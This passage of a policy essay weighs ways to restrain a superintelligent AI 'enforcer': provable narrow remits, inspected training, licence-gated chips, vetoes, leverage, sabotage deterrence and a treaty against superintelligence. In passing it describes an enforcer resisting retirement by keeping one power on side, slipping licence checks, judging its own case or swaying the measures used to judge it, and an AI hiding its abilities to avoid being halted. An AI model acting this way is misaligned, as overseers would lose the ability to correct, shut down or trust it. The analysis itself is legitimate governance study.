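|---|---|
| Two agents | 65% |
| Three agents | 81.3% |
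| Two agents that could send messages | 42.5% |
| Two agents that knew the game had ten rounds | 100% |

In Chupilkin's game, adding a third agent made war more likely, mainly because each agent faced one more possible attacker. That is a bad sign for rival enforcers if one of them could win by striking first. But a successful attacker lost nothing in this game, and two enforcers that could destroy each other's data centres would have more reason to wait. Chupilkin did not test three agents that could talk to one another, which would have been closer to a coalition.

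In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for advice on 100 scenarios about alliances. All seven recommended balancing more often than bandwagoning, buck-passing or seeking dominance. But every scenario offered only balancing and one alternative, so a model choosing at random would have picked balancing half the time.

Most of these models are now well behind the best ones, and none faced real stakes. Recent agents may still be poor at this kind of politics. Anthropic finds that they work well when they can treat another agent as a tool but struggle when they must deal with it as a lasting peer with its own goals.

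## What else could restrain an enforcer that no one can overthrow?

Suppose an AI enforcer is stronger than all its subjects combined, and no rival AI can check it. Its design might still restrain it, as might anything its subjects keep out of its control. Some of these safeguards would hold even if the enforcer wanted to break them, while others only make it less likely to want to. A bank, for example, can choose its manager carefully, or it can fit the vault with a time lock that the manager can't open at night. Careful hiring matters a lot, but only the lock helps once the manager has decided to steal.

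### Safeguards in the enforcer's design

Forethought would restrain the enforcer mostly by giving it a narrow remit. It hopes that people will eventually be able to build an enforcer that provably does nothing except uphold a short code of rules. Engineers can already prove mathematically that some small programs do exactly what their written specifications require. Without a guarantee this strong for the enforcer, Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal. It doesn't think we should trust any government today with so much surveillance, because a system that finds terrorists can also find dissidents.

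It is much harder to prove things about today's AI systems, because their behaviour comes from training and not from rules that engineers wrote. The specification might also be faulty. One reader of *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* asked what the enforcer should do if China sent police officers to Taiwan to arrest people. A proof could show that the enforcer follows its written definition of an invasion, but not that the definition handles such a case sensibly. Another reader pointed to emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model to do one narrow bad thing can make it behave badly in unrelated ways. The reader concluded that an AI trained as a night watchman would probably pick up other values too, so countries couldn't count on it to be politically neutral.

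A sound proof would rule out abuse from the start. If the proof were wrong, a narrow remit alone would not stop the enforcer from exceeding it.

Neyman also wants open training. The major powers would first agree on a document that sets out the enforcer's duties. They would then watch the training closely enough to be sure that the AI was learning to follow it and had no hidden loyalty. Neyman admits that this may be too much to expect, and thinks the powers might have to settle for mostly trusting the process. Inspection is a restraint before launch, because a power that finds a hidden loyalty can refuse to go ahead. But Neyman also wants the enforcer to keep improving itself, so the inspected version would soon be obsolete. Inspectors would have to approve each new version, which they could do only if the enforcer let them.

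#### Amendment and retirement

Under Neyman's plan, the world's major powers could change the enforcer's duties, or retire it, if they all agreed. The rules wouldn't name the United States or China, since those countries may not matter much in a hundred years. Forethought imagines that the enforcers around every star would adopt a new prohibition if everyone voted for it. It warns that people might be stuck with a bad code that was too hard to change, or that rogue actors might rewrite one that was too easy to change.

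A rule of consensus would suit an enforcer that didn't want to retire, because it would have to keep only one major power on its side, just as a guarantor with a strength of 40 had to detach only one of the six cities. Honest disagreement could also protect it. If five powers each had an independent 80% chance of supporting a necessary amendment, all five would support it only about a third of the time. Even if they all agreed, the amendment would work only if the enforcer obeyed them.

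Countries would also disagree about what the existing rules meant. Neyman suggests that a panel of people could settle such questions, or that the enforcer could simulate a panel and follow the simulated decision. An enforcer that simulated the panel would be judging its own case. Human judges could at least announce that the enforcer had broken the rules, even if they couldn't make it stop.

#### Expiry dates

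Forethought's enforcers could switch themselves off once the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another. That is many billions of years away, too late to help anyone alive today.

In an emergency, the Roman Republic could appoint a dictator with nearly full powers for up to six months. According to tradition, Cincinnatus took the post in 458 BC and resigned after sixteen days, once he had dealt with the crisis. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that this worked partly because the dictator lived among people who expected him to step down and could make him suffer if he didn't. The limit failed once generals had armies that would follow them against the state. Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC, and a group of senators stabbed him to death within weeks, but nobody could remove an AI with copies in several data centres that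 way.

An expiry date would be firmer if the enforcer needed other people's help to keep working. For example, its chips might shut down unless several countries renewed the chips' licences every year. That would work even against an enforcer that didn't want to stop, but only until it found a way around the licence checks or made its own chips.

#### Varied designs

Giving each colony a differently designed enforcer, as Forethought suggests, makes it less likely that every enforcer is flawed but more likely that at least one is. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a disastrous flaw. If every colony uses the same design, there is a 1% chance that all the enforcers fail. With ten independent designs, that chance is close to zero, but the chance that at least one is flawed rises to nearly 10%. Ten designs are clearly safer if a flawed enforcer can ruin only its own colony, but more dangerous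 if a single unsupervised colony could destroy the universe, which is one of the main things Forethought wants its enforcers to prevent.

### What could the communities keep for themselves?

Countries might refuse to give the enforcer weapons. Neyman suggests it could then try to prevent wars by diplomacy alone. It could not seize a city, but it also could not stop a Russian army that ignored its advice. Alternatively, countries could arm the enforcer but keep control of something it needed, such as electricity.

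Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models how much this kind of control is worth. People have leverage over an AI if it needs what they supply, or if they can damage it when negotiations fail. If the AI would produce 20% less without people's help, and people could destroy another 5% of its output, their leverage is 25%. An AI that cares nothing about people could then still gain by leaving them enough resources to live as well as they did before AI if that took 10% of the total, but it would do better without a deal if that took 30%.

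Enough leverage makes a good deal possible but doesn't guarantee it. An AI with far more bargaining power might leave people only what they need to keep working. Their leverage also shrinks as the AI's output grows. Damage worth 5 is 5% of an output of 100, but only 0.5% of an output of 1,000. Mohseni compares people who are no longer useful to the horses and mules of the United States, most of which disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

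Suppliers have leverage over the AI only if they control something it can't get elsewhere. If ten countries can sell it the same copper, it can buy from whichever asks for the least. In Mohseni's model, each seller then ends up no better off than if negotiations had failed. To gain leverage, the ten would have to bargain together, and each would be tempted to make a separate deal. But withholding copper is less dangerous than fighting, so a coalition of suppliers might be easier to hold together than a military one.

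Vetoes differ in the same way as the bank's safeguards. If a council can only vote against an operation, its veto works only on an enforcer that is willing to comply. If the enforcer's weapons won't fire until several countries each enter a code, the veto also works on an unwilling enforcer, as long as it has no other weapons. But any one of those countries could then stop it from defending Poland.

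#### Escape into space

Distance might protect communities that left. Forethought considers the possibility that defence is easier than attack in space, so that the people around each star could govern themselves with little fear of conquest. A colony that got away without an enforcer could then keep one out, so escape depends less on the enforcer's goodwill than the other safeguards do. Forethought still wants to prevent such escapes, because a colony that could defend itself could also torture people without interference.

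Escape would do little for those who stayed behind, because an enforcer that needed nothing from them would not mind if they left.

### Would a kindly enforcer still dominate its subjects?

The republican philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination. One party dominates another if it has uncontrolled power to interfere with the other, even if it never does. A slave with a gentle master is still unfree, because the master could become cruel and the slave could do nothing about it. Rost applies this to AI and concludes that even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent governor would dominate its citizens if they could not effectively contest its decisions.

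Pettit's objection applies to any safeguard that only makes the enforcer less likely to misbehave. Even if good training makes the enforcer kind, people still have a master. A lock that the enforcer couldn't open would answer the objection much better, because it would take away some of the enforcer's power to interfere.

However, the alternative to an enforcer is often domination by somebody else. Eighteenth-century Poland had no enforcer above it and was at the mercy of Russia, Prussia and Austria. A small country might reasonably prefer one AI that seemed to mean well to three greedy neighbours, although neighbours sometimes quarrel, which gives the small country a chance to change sides.

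#### Rost's six conditions

Rost asks whether a superintelligent AI could meet the standards we usually apply to powerful unelected bodies such as central banks. The imagined AI does one limited job, such as checking that countries keep a treaty, and at least tries to do it properly. On paper, people can override or dissolve it, and they must renew its authority from time to time.

| Condition | What it requires | Rost's assessment |
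|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for its decisions | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
| Accountability | It must explain itself, and somebody can penalise it | Fails now, but technical progress might help |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Unsolved, but technical progress might help |
| Non-domination | People can effectively contest what it does | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
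| Subsidiarity | It does only what lower levels of government can't | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| Resilience | The wider system survives if it fails | Structural failure that better design might fix |

Rost calls a failure structural if it comes from the gap in ability between us and the AI, and so would occur however we built it. The failure of legitimacy is an example, because even if better tools showed us everything an AI was thinking, we might still be unable to understand it.

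With existing institutions, one check can make up for the weakness of another. A central bank may be secretive about its reasoning, but legislators can still question its governor, compare inflation with the target and choose a different governor next time. These checks all require people who can judge how well the bank is doing. If nobody can tell a superintelligent AI's good decisions from its bad ones, legislators won't know which answers to doubt, when to impose a penalty or what to contest. The checks then fail together, much as several AI systems with the same flaw would miss the same abuses.

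Rost thinks that several AIs with different aims could make the system more resilient, and that independent reviewers could keep an AI within its remit. The European Union has tried something like the second idea by letting national parliaments object that a proposed law goes beyond what the Union needs to do. In 2012 twelve of them objected to a proposal on the right to collective action, such as strikes, and the European Commission withdrew it. But the Commission could legally have continued, and it said it withdrew the proposal for lack of support among member governments.

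A superintelligent AI's remit would be harder to police. Legislatures might keep giving it new jobs because it did the old ones well, and in a crisis people might welcome its help first and approve it afterwards. Its duties might also have vague boundaries. If it claimed that a trade dispute was about to cause a war, reviewers would have to decide whether that was true, but Rost expects people to lose the ability to judge the AI. He may therefore be too hopeful about this repair.

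### Can good results or consent justify such power?

Rost thinks good results are the strongest defence of government by AI. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority can be legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have good reason to do. People must be able to check the authority's record, though they needn't understand its reasoning.

A night-watchman AI's record would be easier to check than that of an AI that managed the economy. Anyone can see whether Russia has invaded Poland, for example. But if the enforcer destroyed a laboratory and announced that it had prevented a plague, people might have no way to check whether there had been any danger. Rost adds that a very capable AI could influence the measures by which people judged it. Even if its record were plainly bad, people who couldn't dismiss it would gain little from knowing that.

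Countries' agreement to the enforcer may not be enough to justify it, though its defenders could also appeal to that agreement. Neyman, making a different point, imagines that in 1700 England had given the other major powers all its parts of Canada in return for the whole Milky Way outside the Earth. Neyman thinks we should reject such a treaty today, because the governments of 1700 didn't speak for us and had no idea what they were giving up. Governments that create a lasting enforcer would be in much the same position towards later generations.

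### What would the founding bargain look like?

Each country's share of the benefits from the founding would depend on what it could expect without an agreement. Suppose two countries would have 50 and 20 if they failed to agree, allowing for the risk of war, and 100 between them if they created an enforcer. If they split the gain of 30 equally, the stronger country ends up with 65 and the weaker with 35. If the weaker country could expect only 5 without an agreement, it would get 27.5 under the same rule.

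A fair-looking bargain can also leave a country worse off than before anyone proposed it. Mohseni points out that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed, and a stronger side may be able to make failure very bad for the weaker one. A country with a payoff of 20 before superintelligence might accept 10 if refusing to sign would leave it with 5.

The weaker country would find it harder to amend the bargain later. Suppose it had received 35 and now wants 45. Before the founding, it could have refused to sign, which would have left the stronger country 15 worse off. Once the enforcer has made war impossible, both countries keep what they have under the charter if they can't agree on an amendment, so the stronger one loses nothing by refusing.

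The reader of Neyman's essay who raised this problem suggested that existing property rights plus a ban on war could be the starting point for later bargains on Earth. This wouldn't settle who should get resources in space, which nobody owns yet. A major power might also refuse to create the enforcer if the starting point left it worse off than it expected to be without one. The founders might then have to answer difficult questions that Neyman hoped to leave for later.

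An enforcer could improve on ordinary treaties by holding states to promises that they often break when they become stronger. But people could not rely on it to enforce promises about its own behaviour. As Mohseni argues, if a law still binds after people have lost their leverage, everything depends on whoever enforces it. Mohseni therefore recommends making commitments while people can still halt the move to more independent AI.

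Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes how, without early deals, one major power could pull ahead, after which it would be too late to negotiate and the losers would get nothing. China and the United States might each agree beforehand to share power because neither knows who will win. If each had an even chance of getting everything or nothing, both might prefer a guaranteed half. Ecuador has no realistic chance of winning to trade away, so it would need some other way to make its refusal to agree matter.

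### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states deter one another from seeking dominance through AI. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear strategy of mutual assured destruction. If one state aggressively tried to get far ahead, its rivals would sabotage the project. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the possible methods as secret sabotage, open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks. A state able to carry out these threats could demand inspections in return for holding back.

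Unlike the states that resisted Qin too late, the saboteurs would act before anyone became too strong to stop, so they would have to recognize the danger early. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that they might miss a real attempt at dominance or mistake ordinary research for one. Suppose that 10 out of 200 AI projects are real attempts, and that intelligence agencies spot nine of them but also wrongly suspect one in ten of the harmless projects. A government that attacked all 28 suspected projects would hit 19 harmless ones.

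Better defences could make this worse. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on threats of missile attack, which would be dangerously unstable. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that powerful states are likely to threaten sabotage anyway, because none would passively let a rival gain a permanent advantage. They think the right stabilising measures could turn this impulse into a system of deterrence. Their argument is a good reason to prepare for such threats, but secret projects would still be just as hard to detect.

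The leverage would go mostly to countries with excellent hackers or long-range missiles. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* presents the whole argument as a forecast about great powers. Smaller countries would benefit if the great powers held one another back, because no unrivalled enforcer would appear. But if America and China built an enforcer together, neither would have a reason to sabotage it, and most other countries wouldn't be able to.

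### A treaty against superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to ban superintelligence, which it believes would probably kill everyone if built with present methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty for MIRI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The ban might last for decades, until researchers had a long record of making AI safe.

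The treaty would forbid anyone to train an AI with more than a trillion trillion calculations, somewhat less than some leading models needed in 2025. Training runs using 1% to 100% of that amount would require written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Owners of more than 16 advanced AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move them to monitored buildings. The treaty would also restrict research, because better methods have cut the computing needed for a given ability by about two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, a permitted training run could achieve what once took 27 times as much computing.

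The United States and China would be the first members of the council that runs the agreement, and either could block its decisions. Scher and colleagues say this reflects geopolitical reality, though other states might win seats if they were powerful or had particular leverage over AI. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but because of its dispute with China, the draft suggests that it simply declare itself bound by the rules, which would give it obligations under the treaty but no vote.

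Other members would get some useful rights. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says any of them could request a surprise inspection, though the council would have to approve it. A member could also leave after twelve months' notice, but during that time the others could make sure it had no means of building superintelligence.

The treaty could also expose weaker states to force. If sanctions and other measures failed, its members could use cyberattacks or military strikes against a superintelligence project in any country. An earlier draft, *Article XII* in If Anyone Builds It, would have forbidden members to retaliate against "measured" strikes. Under the later draft, the council would review whether a strike was necessary and proportionate. A small country would be unlikely to get a fair hearing if America and China had both wanted the attack.

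Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the monitoring to become more authoritarian. They reply that without a treaty, control of superintelligence could fall to between one and ten people.

The treaty would benefit weaker states mainly by preserving the world in which they already have some leverage. The United States and China would remain rivals, and no AI would be strong enough to make coalitions useless. The two might still agree to divide up their neighbours, as the powers around Poland did, but either could change its mind.

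### Joining the first project

Another possibility is to give more countries a share in building advanced AI. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers a project that creates artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI roughly as capable as people at most mental work. If that AI improved fast enough, the project could become a world government even if nobody had planned one. Forethought thinks this strengthens the case for a project run by several democracies, since the others could resist if one became more authoritarian.

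Each member country would have a fixed number of votes, and some would have more than others. One vote per country would give about a hundred small countries at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. One vote per person would reward whichever country increased its population fastest, perhaps by creating digital citizens.

Small members still wouldn't have much control. Forethought proposes giving countries other than the United States real influence over a few decisions and leaving daily operations to the Americans. This might make the plan acceptable to the US government, but many abuses happen in daily operations.

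Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* takes Intelsat as its main model. The United States and its partners founded Intelsat in 1964 to run communications satellites, under temporary terms that initially gave the United States about 61% of the vote. They later renegotiated those terms, and the permanent agreement of 1971 limited any member to 40%. Intelsat is a good example of a leading power accepting less control, but the United States still needed its partners' ground stations and telephone traffic. A project with superintelligence might need nothing from its partners by the time its temporary terms ran out.

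Countries outside the project might have more leverage than its smallest members. Forethought notes that they could threaten war, or withhold equipment for making chips, until the leading country shared its AI. It therefore recommends offering outsiders large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty. Broad membership would protect members from one another, but outsiders would have less leverage if the project included more of the powerful countries and the whole chip industry. They would also find it hard to enforce a promise once the project could defeat them all.

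### Pacing by AI companies

AI companies could also choose to approach superintelligence more slowly, or their governments could make them. For example, companies could wait a few months before using a strong new model to help build the next one, or agree not to build models above a certain level of ability until their safeguards were adequate.

Mohseni gives a reason not to base the decision to halt an AI on its ability alone. If people will stop any AI that seems too capable, even a well-meaning one may have an incentive to hide what it can do.

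Under such arrangements, the leading companies and their governments would hold most of the power to delay or approve a model. Each delay would give a country such as Kenya more time to bargain over a future enforcer, but no new leverage.
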